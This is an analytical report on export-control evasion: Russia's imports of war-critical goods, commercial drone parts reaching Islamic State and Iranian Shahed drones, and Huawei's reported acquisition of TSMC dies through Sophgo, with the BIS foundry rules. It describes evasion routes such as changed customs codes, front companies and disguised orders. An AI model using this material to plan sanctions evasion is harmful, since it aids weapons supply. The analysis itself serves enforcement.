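CEPII (2025), a French research centre, distinguishes circumvention, in which the sanctioned product itself reaches the country through an intermediary, from other changes of supplier. Russia has done both. In 2021 it bought static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, about equally from China and the coalition. By 2025 China supplied 95 per cent of the converter exports to Russia that its partners reported, which probably reflects a change of supplier rather than circumvention. For processors and other integrated circuits,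 Hong Kong took over the coalition's trade, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of those chips are still coalition products.

An earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes how hard these chips were to replace. The Netherlands sold Russia about $20 million of Tier 1 goods a month in 2021, and $63 million that December. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its reported sales have hardly made up for the Dutch trade alone.

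Other routes opened and closed quickly. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3 electronics from India. Purchases reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. The US president had authorised sanctions in December 2023 on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry, and the deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned India's banking association in July 2024. The timing suggests that the warning worked, though Risinger and colleagues think that Indian and Russian efforts to balance their trade also played a part.

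### What Russia pays

Russia pays more for restricted goods than it used to. A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods rose by 9 per cent for other countries.

Risinger and Hilgenstock compared the prices that Russia and other importers paid for each product in each month. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about 300 per cent more than China's other customers did, or four times as much. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

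The two premiums measure different things, and they can differ because Russia buys some electronics from non-Chinese suppliers at or below the world price. Both reflect more than the cost of sanctions. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because Russian factories ordered better versions of the same products. A tariff code for machine tools covers both cheap and expensive machines, so a shift towards expensive ones looks like a price rise. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their conclusions depend heavily on how they handle the data, including how they treat extreme prices.

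Machine tools are the clearest case of Russia paying more because it has few suppliers to choose from. Before the invasion, it bought most of them from coalition countries, where the leading manufacturers are based. It then turned to Chinese makers, and the premium it paid rose to nearly 300 per cent. Machine tools are also the only tier in which Russian imports have increased since 2022. If that increase is measured by value, higher prices account for part of it, and Russia may have received fewer additional machines than the total suggests.

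### Did the controls fail?

In 2024 many of the researchers closest to the data thought the controls were failing. *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, said the ban on technology exports "is not working" and put Russia's high-priority imports in 2023 at $12.5 billion, or about $1.04 billion a month. This matches KSE Institute's pre-war average, though the two counts may use different versions of the high-priority list. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) also found imports close to their pre-war level.

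Two years later, Risinger and Hilgenstock concluded that the controls had drastically reduced Russia's access. The total value of imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period, even though the arms industry needed more of these goods than before.

Part of this disagreement comes from the data used. The 2024 KSE study used Russian import data. The 2026 editions use exports reported by Russia's partners, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that such reports miss a meaningful amount of trade, especially from China and Hong Kong. Exporters had little reason to hide sales to Russia before 2022 and have had a strong one since, so the reports probably omit a larger share of trade now and overstate the percentage fall. KSE Institute titled its third-quarter 2026 edition *Official Trade Data May Understate Russia's Imports of War-Critical Goods*.

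The controls also seem to have become more effective. In *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues estimate that the EU's bans raised trade costs by only 19 per cent, far less than a fully enforced ban would. But they credit stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 with reducing exports to 8 per cent of the pre-war level, a drop that a study ending in 2023 would have missed.

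Weapons production may not fall when total imports do, because arms makers can outbid other companies for scarce chips. Makers of lifts or cash registers may run short first. Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues put Russian missile production at about 50 a month in 2022 and about 115 by the end of 2023, and Ukrainian investigators continue to find Western parts in Russian weapons. This is strong evidence that the controls did not cut off the missile factories' supply of chips in those years. The controls may still have limited production, but nobody knows how many missiles Russia would have built with unrestricted access.

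There is a stronger case that export controls raised Russia's costs than that they delayed its supplies. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the new supply routes through China and Turkey took only about two to four months to appear. That would be a failure if the goal was to halt production, but it could be a partial success if the goal was to make each missile more expensive. Kolyandr, a commentator on the Russian economy, argues that politicians should not promise a complete ban because nobody could maintain one, and expects tighter checks to force Russia to use more layers of intermediaries.

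### What customs data miss

A shipper can change the product code partway through the route. *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine, traces a large shipment from a manufacturer of measuring systems for machine tools. In March 2023, one of the manufacturer's EU subsidiaries sent the goods to a broker in Turkey under general codes for measuring instruments and software. In early April, the broker sent a similar shipment to the manufacturer's Russian subsidiary under machine-tool component codes that the EU had restricted in December 2022. A search of EU exports for the restricted codes would have missed the shipment to Turkey.

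A change of customs code is suspicious but does not prove that anyone lied, because one item can fit several codes. A control screen may count as a display or as part of the machine it operates. B4Ukraine describes an Italian company that sent machine-tool parts to a Russian supplier under six codes, only one of which was restricted at the time.

Other trade is missing because governments don't publish it. Russia stopped releasing detailed statistics in 2022, and the transaction records that researchers obtained unofficially became incomplete after 2023. The Insider (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, found no records for 180 categories of complex goods in the 2025 data, although the importers still appeared to be in business. The United Arab Emirates reports no product-level trade to the United Nations database that researchers use, yet it supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's high-priority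 imports in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures ran only to early 2024 at the time Risinger and colleagues compiled their data.

Trade across the Kazakh border is especially hard to measure because Russia and Kazakhstan share a customs union and lorries can cross with incomplete papers. Russia began to tighten checks there in late 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) cites importers and logistics firms who said that up to 10 per cent of Russia's imports were stuck at the border by November. Parallel imports are goods that enter without the brand owner's permission, and they include clothing as well as electronics, so their decline is weak evidence about chips. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland institute, recorded a rise of over 20 per cent in China's exports to Russia in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers all goods and calls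 for the same caution.

### Countermeasures up to 2026

Governments knew about some of the rerouting long before they closed the routes. B4Ukraine notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security publicly identified Armenia as a diversion hub in June 2022, four months after the invasion. According to KSE Institute figures, Russia imported about $14 billion of high-priority goods between August 2022 and October 2023.

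Since March 2024, Article 12g of the EU's Russia sanctions regulation has made exporters partly responsible for keeping high-priority goods out of Russia. When an EU company sells these goods to a buyer outside a group of partner countries, the contract must forbid re-export to Russia and provide a remedy if the buyer violates that term. An exporter that learns of a violation must tell its national authorities.

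This clause gives an honest distributor a reason to question its customers and gives the exporter grounds to cut off a dishonest distributor. It does little against a front company, which can sign and then disappear. In April 2026 the EU introduced a similar clause for sales of oil tankers. A tanker seller who carried out proper checks and acted in good faith is not liable if the buyer breaches that clause.

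The April 2026 regulation also restricts EU exports to Kyrgyzstan under two codes, one for metalworking machining centres and the other for network equipment. The EU had asked the Kyrgyz authorities several times to stop re-exports of high-priority goods to Russia, and judged their response insufficient. Restricting exports to the whole country avoids the need to prove what each trader knew, but it also denies the equipment to Kyrgyz factories and telephone companies that want it for themselves. Traders can respond by using a different code or a neighbouring country.

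The same package put 60 more organisations under tighter export restrictions, some of them outside Russia. The United States also restricts named companies through its Entity List, and in September 2025 BIS extended many of those restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. That would have made it harder to avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary. But Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 and planned to reinstate it on 9 November 2026.

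Prosecutors have had little success against exporters in Europe. Authorities in the EU, Britain and Switzerland had announced more than 2,000 sanctions investigations of all kinds by April 2024, but B4Ukraine cites a count of only eight prison sentences for Russia-related offences since the invasion. In Stuttgart, prosecutors had closed 44 of 52 cases without action, often because they could not show intent. B4Ukraine partly blames EU law. The rule on unlisted goods for military use applies when an exporter "is aware" of that use, so a company can protect itself by not asking how its goods will be used. The group wants the rule to cover exporters who have reasonable cause to suspect a military use, and wants the EU to require exporters to check their customers.

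## Commercial drones and drone parts

Small drones and their parts often reach armies and armed groups through sales that officials have no reason to question. Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017, got hobby drones that had passed through shops and websites, and ordered parts using PayPal. Iran and Russia build long-range attack drones largely from electronics that ordinary distributors stock. Many of these goods needed no export licence when the maker sold them. Investigators learned about much of the trade only by examining wreckage and asking each seller in turn who had bought the part.

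### Shops, websites and a phone dealer

Islamic State fitted quadcopters with plastic tubes and release mechanisms to drop grenades. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month around the peak in spring 2017. Military officials believed the bombs killed more than a dozen people in all.

Much of what is known about the quadcopters' origins comes from Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020). Conflict Armament Research (CAR) is a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones and traces where they came from. It examined 28 Chinese-made quadcopters that Iraqi forces recovered between December 2016 and September 2019, and traced seven to distributors: two each in Kuwait and Singapore, and one each in Lebanon, Turkey and Uzbekistan.

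The distributor shipped one of the Singapore drones in August 2016, as part of an order of 150 for CMMV International Trading, a Dubai company. CMMV told CAR that it sold all its quadcopters one at a time, for cash, at its small electronics shop on a side street. At the time it kept no record of the customers or of the serial numbers they bought. None of this would have looked strange, since shops order stock in bulk and a customer who pays cash for a single drone is probably a hobbyist.

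Customs data would have been little help, because the manufacturer's shipping documents described the quadcopters it sent directly to CMMV as "digital cameras" and the customs code for the shipments also covered toys. Emirati imports from Hong Kong under that code jumped in 2016, but CAR warns that other goods and other importers account for some of the rise.

CAR suggests that Islamic State's quadcopters came from so many places partly because each one was expensive. A bulk order would have required a large bank transfer, which investigators could have traced.

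Islamic State ordered more specialised equipment directly from the firms that sold it. Evidence from an American terrorism case describes purchases by Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had run technology companies in Wales before he joined the group in Syria. According to Rassler, Sujan and his brother used those companies to buy from at least nine sellers between October 2014 and August 2015. On 24 March 2015, Sujan bought $1,376 of drone parts from one seller, then placed the same order 11 more times that day. The purchases appear to have been legal.

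One of Sujan's companies sold till systems to restaurants. In December 2014 it paid a German supplier €2,400 for a micro-turbine (a small jet engine) and had it sent to the address of a mobile-phone dealer in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about 50 km from the border crossing into Islamic State territory. Around the same time, the phone dealer placed a single order with an Istanbul chemical distributor for six tonnes of aluminium paste, a paint ingredient that Islamic State used in explosives.

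Turkish police arrested the dealer and two of his brothers in July 2015, after four months of surveillance, and prosecutors charged them with membership of an armed terrorist organisation. One brother told CAR that he was released after 17 months because his sales records cleared him. He also said the business had never sold to Islamic State or dealt with Sujan. CAR found no evidence that the family knew what the goods were for.

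Each supplier knew only part of this. The German firm knew a cash register company wanted a jet engine, and the chemical distributor knew a phone dealer wanted paint ingredients. Ordinary business rules occasionally stopped a purchase. An American seller sent three surveillance detectors to Şanlıurfa in February 2015, but cancelled an order for ten more the next month because the seller had to ship to the address on the buyer's PayPal account. Turkish authorities also held a parcel of rocket altimeters that summer, then returned it to the seller.

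### How a component trace works

Investigators start a trace by photographing a recovered item and recording the model, serial or lot number and any production date marked on it. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) then asks the manufacturer who first bought the item. If the buyer was a distributor, CAR asks the distributor the same question, and continues from buyer to buyer until someone has no record or doesn't reply. CAR describes this work in its part of Hayes's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025). Between February 2022 and April 2025, it sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests about parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons recovered in Ukraine.

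A complete drone usually has its own serial number, but many electronic parts don't. The maker of a part may be able to identify only the batch it came from, and may have sold parts from that batch to several customers.

In 2023, CAR found a Japanese-made part in the wreckage of an Iranian Shahed 136 drone in Ukraine. UN experts on Yemen had seen the same model of part in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, CAR established that the parts came from one production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The paperwork listed a Chinese electronics firm as the end user, and CAR traced the parts no further. The Hong Kong company is now under sanctions, but it wasn't in 2017, so checking its name against a sanctions list would not have alerted the manufacturer.

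This trace is also relevant to the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. Hayes describes several cases in which parts of Houthi drones and missiles had Chinese brands or had come through logistics firms in China. The Japanese part links drone supply in the Middle East to drone supply in Ukraine. It doesn't show that the Houthis bought the part themselves, because Iran could have bought the whole batch and passed on finished drones or kits.

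Other parts move much faster. A Chinese company made a small voltage converter between 9 and 15 January 2023. CAR found it in a Shahed 136 that Ukrainian forces recovered on 22 April, 97 to 103 days later. In that time, someone bought the converter and got it to Iran, where workers built it into the unit that measures the drone's airspeed and altitude. Iran delivered the drone to Russia, which launched it. CAR did not publish the sales in between, but the dates show that Iran was still able to buy new parts and was not just using up an old stockpile.

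When CAR compares many traces, it can find a seller who would not stand out in any one of them. Hundreds of supply chains for different makers' products led back to a handful of large distributors. One European company made a part in November 2017 and another in March 2021, and shipped each to the same Hong Kong distributor a month later. Both kinds of part turned up in North Korean missiles that CAR examined in 2024. A government trying to interrupt the trade could do more by questioning that distributor than by questioning the manufacturer, whose exports were legal.

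### What the Shahed drones contained

The Shahed 136 has a reported range of up to 2,000 km and explodes when it hits its target. Russia began using Iranian drones against Ukraine in September 2022, then started making its own version, the Geran-2. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a $1.75 billion agreement with Iran for production at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan originally meant for Western investors. Hayes cites a research institute's estimate that Alabuga made at least 4,700 drones between January and August 2024.

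CAR documented nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones between 2022 and 2024. It identified the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of those came from companies headquartered in 13 countries outside Russia and Iran.

American brands are common, but estimates of their share vary widely. CAR inspected four drones in November 2022, according to The Iran Primer, and The Daily Beast reported that US-based companies had made 82 per cent of the parts. StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025) cites a later CAR figure of 57 per cent for 2024. United24 Media and Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses three distinct turboprop Shahed drone variants* reported counts that Ukrainian officials published for three versions of the drone.

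| Version | Imported parts | Parts from the United States | US share of imported parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Iran | 105 | 40 | 38% |
| Built in Russia, "Izhevsk" | 112 | 40 | 36% |
| Built in Russia, "Alabuga" | 294 | 100 | 34% |

The Alabuga version contains two and a half times as many American parts as the Iranian one. Its American share is lower only because the number of parts from elsewhere, including 120 from China or Taiwan, grew by an even larger factor. The lower share is therefore not evidence that export controls are working. The officials also counted China and Taiwan together, so their figures don't show how many of the 120 parts came from Taiwan, the only one of the two in the sanctions coalition.

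Production dates are stronger evidence than brands that the trade has continued. Half of the datable parts in CAR's 2022 sample were from the previous two years. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's sanctions commissioner, said that many imported parts in the three versions dated from 2022, 2023 and even 2024. A part made in 2023 must have been sold after the 2022 controls. An older date proves much less about when a part was sold, because the part may have sat in a Hong Kong warehouse for years before the sale.

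Drones depend on foreign parts more than Russian missiles do. In a CAR sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, about 7 per cent of the drone parts were Russian-made, compared with 36 per cent of the missile parts. In one Kh-69 cruise missile built in 2024, Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 per cent of those dated 2023. The increase may mean that Russian industry has learned to replace imports. It may also reflect delays in supply, because foreign parts take longer to arrive when they pass through several dealers, so the newest parts in a weapon tend to be local. One missile is not enough evidence to tell which explanation matters more.

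Governments seem to be watching the right goods. CAR compared parts from Shahed-type drones, the Kh-69 and a North Korean missile with the high-priority list used for Russia, and fewer than 10 per cent of the parts fell outside it.

### What wreckage cannot show

CAR can examine only the weapons that local forces recover and let its teams see. A drone that crashes intact yields far more parts than one that explodes, so a few well-preserved wrecks can account for most of the parts in a sample. Each part also counts equally in the percentages, whether it is a cheap voltage regulator or the processor that guides the drone.

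CAR could not identify the brand on roughly three in ten parts from the 20 Shahed-type drones. Fire and impact probably destroyed many of the markings, but someone may also have scraped some off, and would have had most reason to do so on parts that could expose a supplier. If so, the parts investigators can identify aren't a random sample. The treatment of unmarked parts may also explain some of the disagreement over American brands. Of all the parts CAR documented in Iranian drones up to April 2025, including those with no readable brand, 48 per cent had American marks.

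As with the Russian customs records, a part's brand does not show which factory made it or who sold it. CAR has also confirmed with manufacturers that some of the branded parts were counterfeit. B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US* attributed 69 per cent of 174 foreign parts to American companies but named China as the main supplier. CAR found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had sold drone or missile parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the invasion. It also found no evidence that any of them had known before the sale how the buyer would use the parts.

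The evidence can also arrive years late. CAR published its trace of the Dubai quadcopter in December 2020, more than four years after the shop's order and well after Islamic State had lost its territory. That was too late to affect the battle for Mosul, but the findings could still help sellers recognise similar buyers.

### Chinese controls and makers' limits

China could in principle restrict this trade more effectively than Western governments, because it makes most of the world's hobby drones and many of their parts. In September 2023, its Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences for certain drone engines, cameras and radio equipment. The rules also covered some high-performance consumer drones for a year, and barred exporters from knowingly selling any other civilian drone for military use. That ban has the same weakness as the EU rule on unlisted goods, because an exporter that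 sells to a shop in Dubai can truthfully say it knows of no military use.

Public evidence does not suggest that these controls cut Russia off from foreign parts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026) reports that Russia still relies on Western and Chinese suppliers for parts of its Geran drones, including the engine, fuel pump and navigation system. Ukrainian intelligence has found Chinese parts replacing American ones, according to Ukrinform's *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones*. Many of the electronics are general-purpose, like the voltage converter of January 2023, so a list of specialised drone equipment would not cover them. The controls may have made engines or cameras more expensive or slower to obtain, but investigators can't tell this from wreckage, because an engine looks the same whatever the buyer paid.

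Drone makers can impose their own limits, some of which work even after a sale. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker, stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but this did not affect drones already in shops in other countries. DJI has also required owners to log in and activate their drones, which lets it apply each country's flight restrictions.

Activating a drone leaves a record that a cash sale does not. Rassler describes an Islamic State drone ordered through an Indian website in August 2016. Someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it turned up in Tal Afar, Iraq, soon afterwards. The user may have disguised the activation location, but the combination of countries would have justified an inquiry if anyone had been comparing the records.

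During the battle for Mosul, the coalition fighting Islamic State tried to cover the city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Islamic State reportedly tried to get around it by changing the drones' software or covering their GPS receivers with aluminium, though Rassler is unsure whether either method worked. Reported sightings of the group's drones fell to seven in September 2017, but Islamic State had lost Mosul by then, so the no-fly zone can't explain much of the drop.

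The United Arab Emirates introduced individual registration for drones in May 2017, nine months after the Dubai shop's order of 150. A buyer could still use a friend's name, but investigators who traced a drone to the shop would have a name to start from.

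## Huawei's stock of chips made abroad

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, allegedly got the main parts of its AI processors directly from the factory, through another Chinese company that ordered them in its own name. Islamic State's drones, by contrast, passed through dealers and shops after they left the factory. Government officials told CSIS, a Washington research institute, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processor parts and that Huawei had them all. Huawei also stockpiled the fast memory its processors need, which some Chinese companies could buy legally until the United States restricted it in December 2024. The memory is probably scarcer than the processor parts.

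### Sophgo's order at TSMC

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It prints many copies of a design on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. The foundry or a separate packaging company joins one or more dies to memory to make a finished AI processor.

US controls prevented Huawei from buying advanced chips from TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered what looked like its own chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates the purchases to 2024. Press accounts give no date for Sophgo's first order, so it is unclear how long detection took.

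The alleged scheme came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses electronics, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die inside. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, Sophgo had ordered chips that reportedly matched it. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Reuters reported this in October 2024, about two weeks after TSMC had notified the United States, but could not determine how the die had reached Huawei.

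Until then, the usual view was that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made the 910B. A TSMC die did not necessarily mean a violation, since TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 before the restrictions and Huawei could have been using up old stock. In *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Tom's Hardware doubted that Huawei had kept enough to sell over half a million processors in 2024. Leftover dies should also have had the original layout, but die photographs discussed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the 910B has fewer processing cores than the original's 32, along with other significant differences.

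Only TSMC was well placed to notice the problem before the dies left Taiwan. A customs officer would have seen just a Chinese chip company importing chips, and a bank would have seen just that company paying its manufacturer. But a foundry can have trouble judging what it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

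In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors (the switches that do a chip's calculations) and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to build it into a more powerful processor. Huawei's later Ascend 910C shows how this can be done, because it combines two 910B dies in one processor.

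### How many dies?

The CSIS figure of more than 2 million dies comes from unnamed government officials. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from about $500 million worth of wafers it bought through Sophgo. That is roughly $172 per die.

An analyst can estimate the number of dies by dividing total spending by the price of a wafer, then multiplying by the number of dies on each. If a wafer cost $10,000, a round number chosen for illustration, $500 million would buy 50,000 of them, and each would have to yield 58 dies to reach 2.9 million. At $12,000 a wafer, the same spending would give only 2.4 million dies. A modest error in the assumed price could therefore explain much of the gap between the two estimates. They may not conflict, since "more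 than 2 million" is a minimum.

Some reports count each die as a processor, which can double the apparent size of the stock. Notebookcheck, for example, refers to TSMC dies for nearly 3 million Ascend chips. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million of them.

Huawei still had the dies that TSMC delivered before its halt. In August 2025, ten months after the halt, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. The teardown again found TSMC dies.

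### Buying memory and machines before a ban

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. The United States introduced specific controls on it with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also tightened controls on chipmaking machines. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

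A buyer who expects a ban has reason to stock up, and a seller has no legal duty to refuse before the ban applies. Officials may be able to see the purchases in trade data, but they can stop them only by bringing the ban forward. The best available estimate of Huawei's memory stock comes from CSIS, which believed that Huawei had enough for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Converting this into a number of memory stacks would require knowing how many processors Huawei planned to make.

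Some of these purchases may have been illegal. The 910C contains older-generation memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Both say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US introduced controls in 2020, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Huawei may have bought some of the memory before then. Other Chinese companies could still buy such memory until December 2024, and one of them may have passed it on. In that case, the transfer to Huawei could have been illegal even if the first sale was legal.

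Purchases of machines are even harder to quantify. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) found that China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions, but this ranking doesn't show how many machines China bought early because it expected a rule and how many it would have bought anyway.

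Russia stockpiled high-priority goods before invading Ukraine. In the last quarter of 2021, it imported about $2.1 billion more of them than its usual monthly average would imply, an excess equal to more than two months of normal purchases. A better estimate for Chinese purchases of machines would use the same calculation, which requires monthly imports of the affected models and an estimate of how many machines Chinese factories needed for their planned expansion.

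Chipmaking machines bought just before a ban can weaken it for longer than stockpiled memory can, because a machine can produce dies for many years if its owner can get spare parts and repairs. Each memory stack goes into only one processor.

### Why dies alone are not enough

The output of finished processors depends on how many dies work, how much memory is available and how many processors survive packaging. For a processor with two dies, the relationship is

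*N* = *p* × min(*uD*/2, *M*/*m*).

Here *D* is the number of dies, *u* the share that work, *M* the number of memory stacks, *m* the number each processor needs, and *p* the share of assembled processors that work. The smaller of the two terms in brackets limits how many processors can be assembled. Packaging failures reduce output whichever part is scarcer, because a failed processor can waste both good dies and good memory.

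Two million dies would make 1 million pairs if they all worked. Particle.news cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The table assumes that CSIS's "year of production" meant a year at the 2025 rate, and ignores packaging losses. Its last column gives the minimum share of dies that must work for Huawei's dies to last as long as its memory.

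| How long the memory lasts | Processors it allows | Dies left over if all work | Share of working dies at which both run out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300,000 | 1.4 million | 30% |
| 2 years | 600,000 | 800,000 | 60% |
| 3 years | 900,000 | 200,000 | 90% |

If the memory lasted only a little more than a year, it would limit Huawei's production unless about two-thirds of the TSMC dies were defective. In that case, extra dies from SMIC would not help, because Huawei would already have more dies than it could use. Patel also warned that China might run short of this memory, since Chinese producers such as ChangXin Memory Technologies were still far from making it at scale.

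Huawei's reported plans give some reason to doubt this. They included up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die processors. Huawei would have little reason to plan for so many dies unless it expected to have enough memory for them. It may have had more memory in stock than CSIS thought, or another supplier, or its plan may have been too optimistic.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

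BIS responded to the risk of disguised orders with a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, about three months after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Around the same time it added 16 companies to its Entity List, 14 listed under China and two under Singapore. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the rule's new customer checks as adding to the foundries' existing duties.

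Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must now presume that an advanced logic chip, meaning one that processes data, is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption applies to chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or a newer generation (smaller numbers are newer), if they also meet certain transistor-count criteria. A foundry knows which technology it is using and can check the number of transistors with the packaging company, so it no longer has to rely on the customer's description of the chip's performance.

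An approved chip designer can overcome the presumption by vouching for its own chip. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, after reviewing their records. An "authorized" designer can do the same with less vetting in advance. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of countries that Washington trusts on export controls, and it cannot be located in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter. This includes a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or who names a freight company as the final destination.

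Chinese designers cannot be approved or authorized because BIS reasoned that they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Until November 2026, however, they could still overcome the presumption for a chip if the company that packaged it attested that the finished product's transistor count was below the limit. That company had to be the foundry itself or one of 24 approved packaging companies.

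A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until 19 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Reuters could not verify the terms on which TSMC made their chips.

The foundry rule also became harder to interpret in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licence rule for AI chips issued that January. The foundry rule relied on the same worldwide licence requirement for sales outside China. A foundry could still have to presume that a chip was controlled but not know whether it needed a licence to send the chip to Singapore, for example. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might think they could send loose dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He wrote that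 Huawei had obtained its dies through exports of this kind, and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.

### The changes of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, as part of a wider rule on access to AI computing, BIS closed the packaging route to Chinese designers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer overcome the presumption if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country on the US restricted lists, or one of five newly controlled countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for controlled data-centre chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

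TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders unless the customer obtained a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre technology, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. This is a severe restriction because most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre technology or newer.

The new BIS chip rule is hurting companies with no link to Huawei. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held some shipments for non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars as well as data-centre chips. Holland & Knight point out that advanced-chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot be authorized, and face immediate disruption unless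 BIS has already approved them.

### Would the rule have caught Sophgo's order?

The answer depends on what the customer reveals about itself and who packages the dies. The table compares four possible orders for an advanced AI die.

| Customer and order | Rule of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese designer that takes loose dies | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Chinese designer whose finished chip an approved packager certifies as below the transistor limit | No licence needed under the presumption | Licence needed |
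| A Singapore front company, neither approved nor authorized, that takes loose dies | Licence needed as written, but unclear after May 2025 | Licence needed |
| A Taiwanese front company with a hidden Chinese owner | May pass as an authorized designer | May pass as an authorized designer |

Sophgo's alleged order probably belongs in the first row. Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, and the committee chairman's letter says that Huawei obtained dies that had been exported unpackaged. If the letter is right, the January 2025 rule would have required TSMC to get a licence even if it had no idea that Huawei was involved. That is a big improvement on the 2023 warning sign, which did not cover dies with fewer than 50 billion transistors. The rule would have stopped the order only if TSMC applied it correctly and BIS refused the licence.

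A hidden owner is harder to detect. A front company in Taiwan can give a local address, fill in the questionnaire and agree to quarterly reports. BIS originally planned to require designers to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to remain authorized, but it moved the deadline to 31 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An applicant then keeps its authorized status for only 180 days. These deadlines limit how long a front company can operate without government vetting, but a foundry can deliver many dies in that time.

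TSMC's new guidance requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They may expose a front company whose real owner appears in corporate records, but are less likely to catch one whose registered owner is secretly acting for someone else.

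## The resale market for banned Nvidia chips in China and estimates of its size

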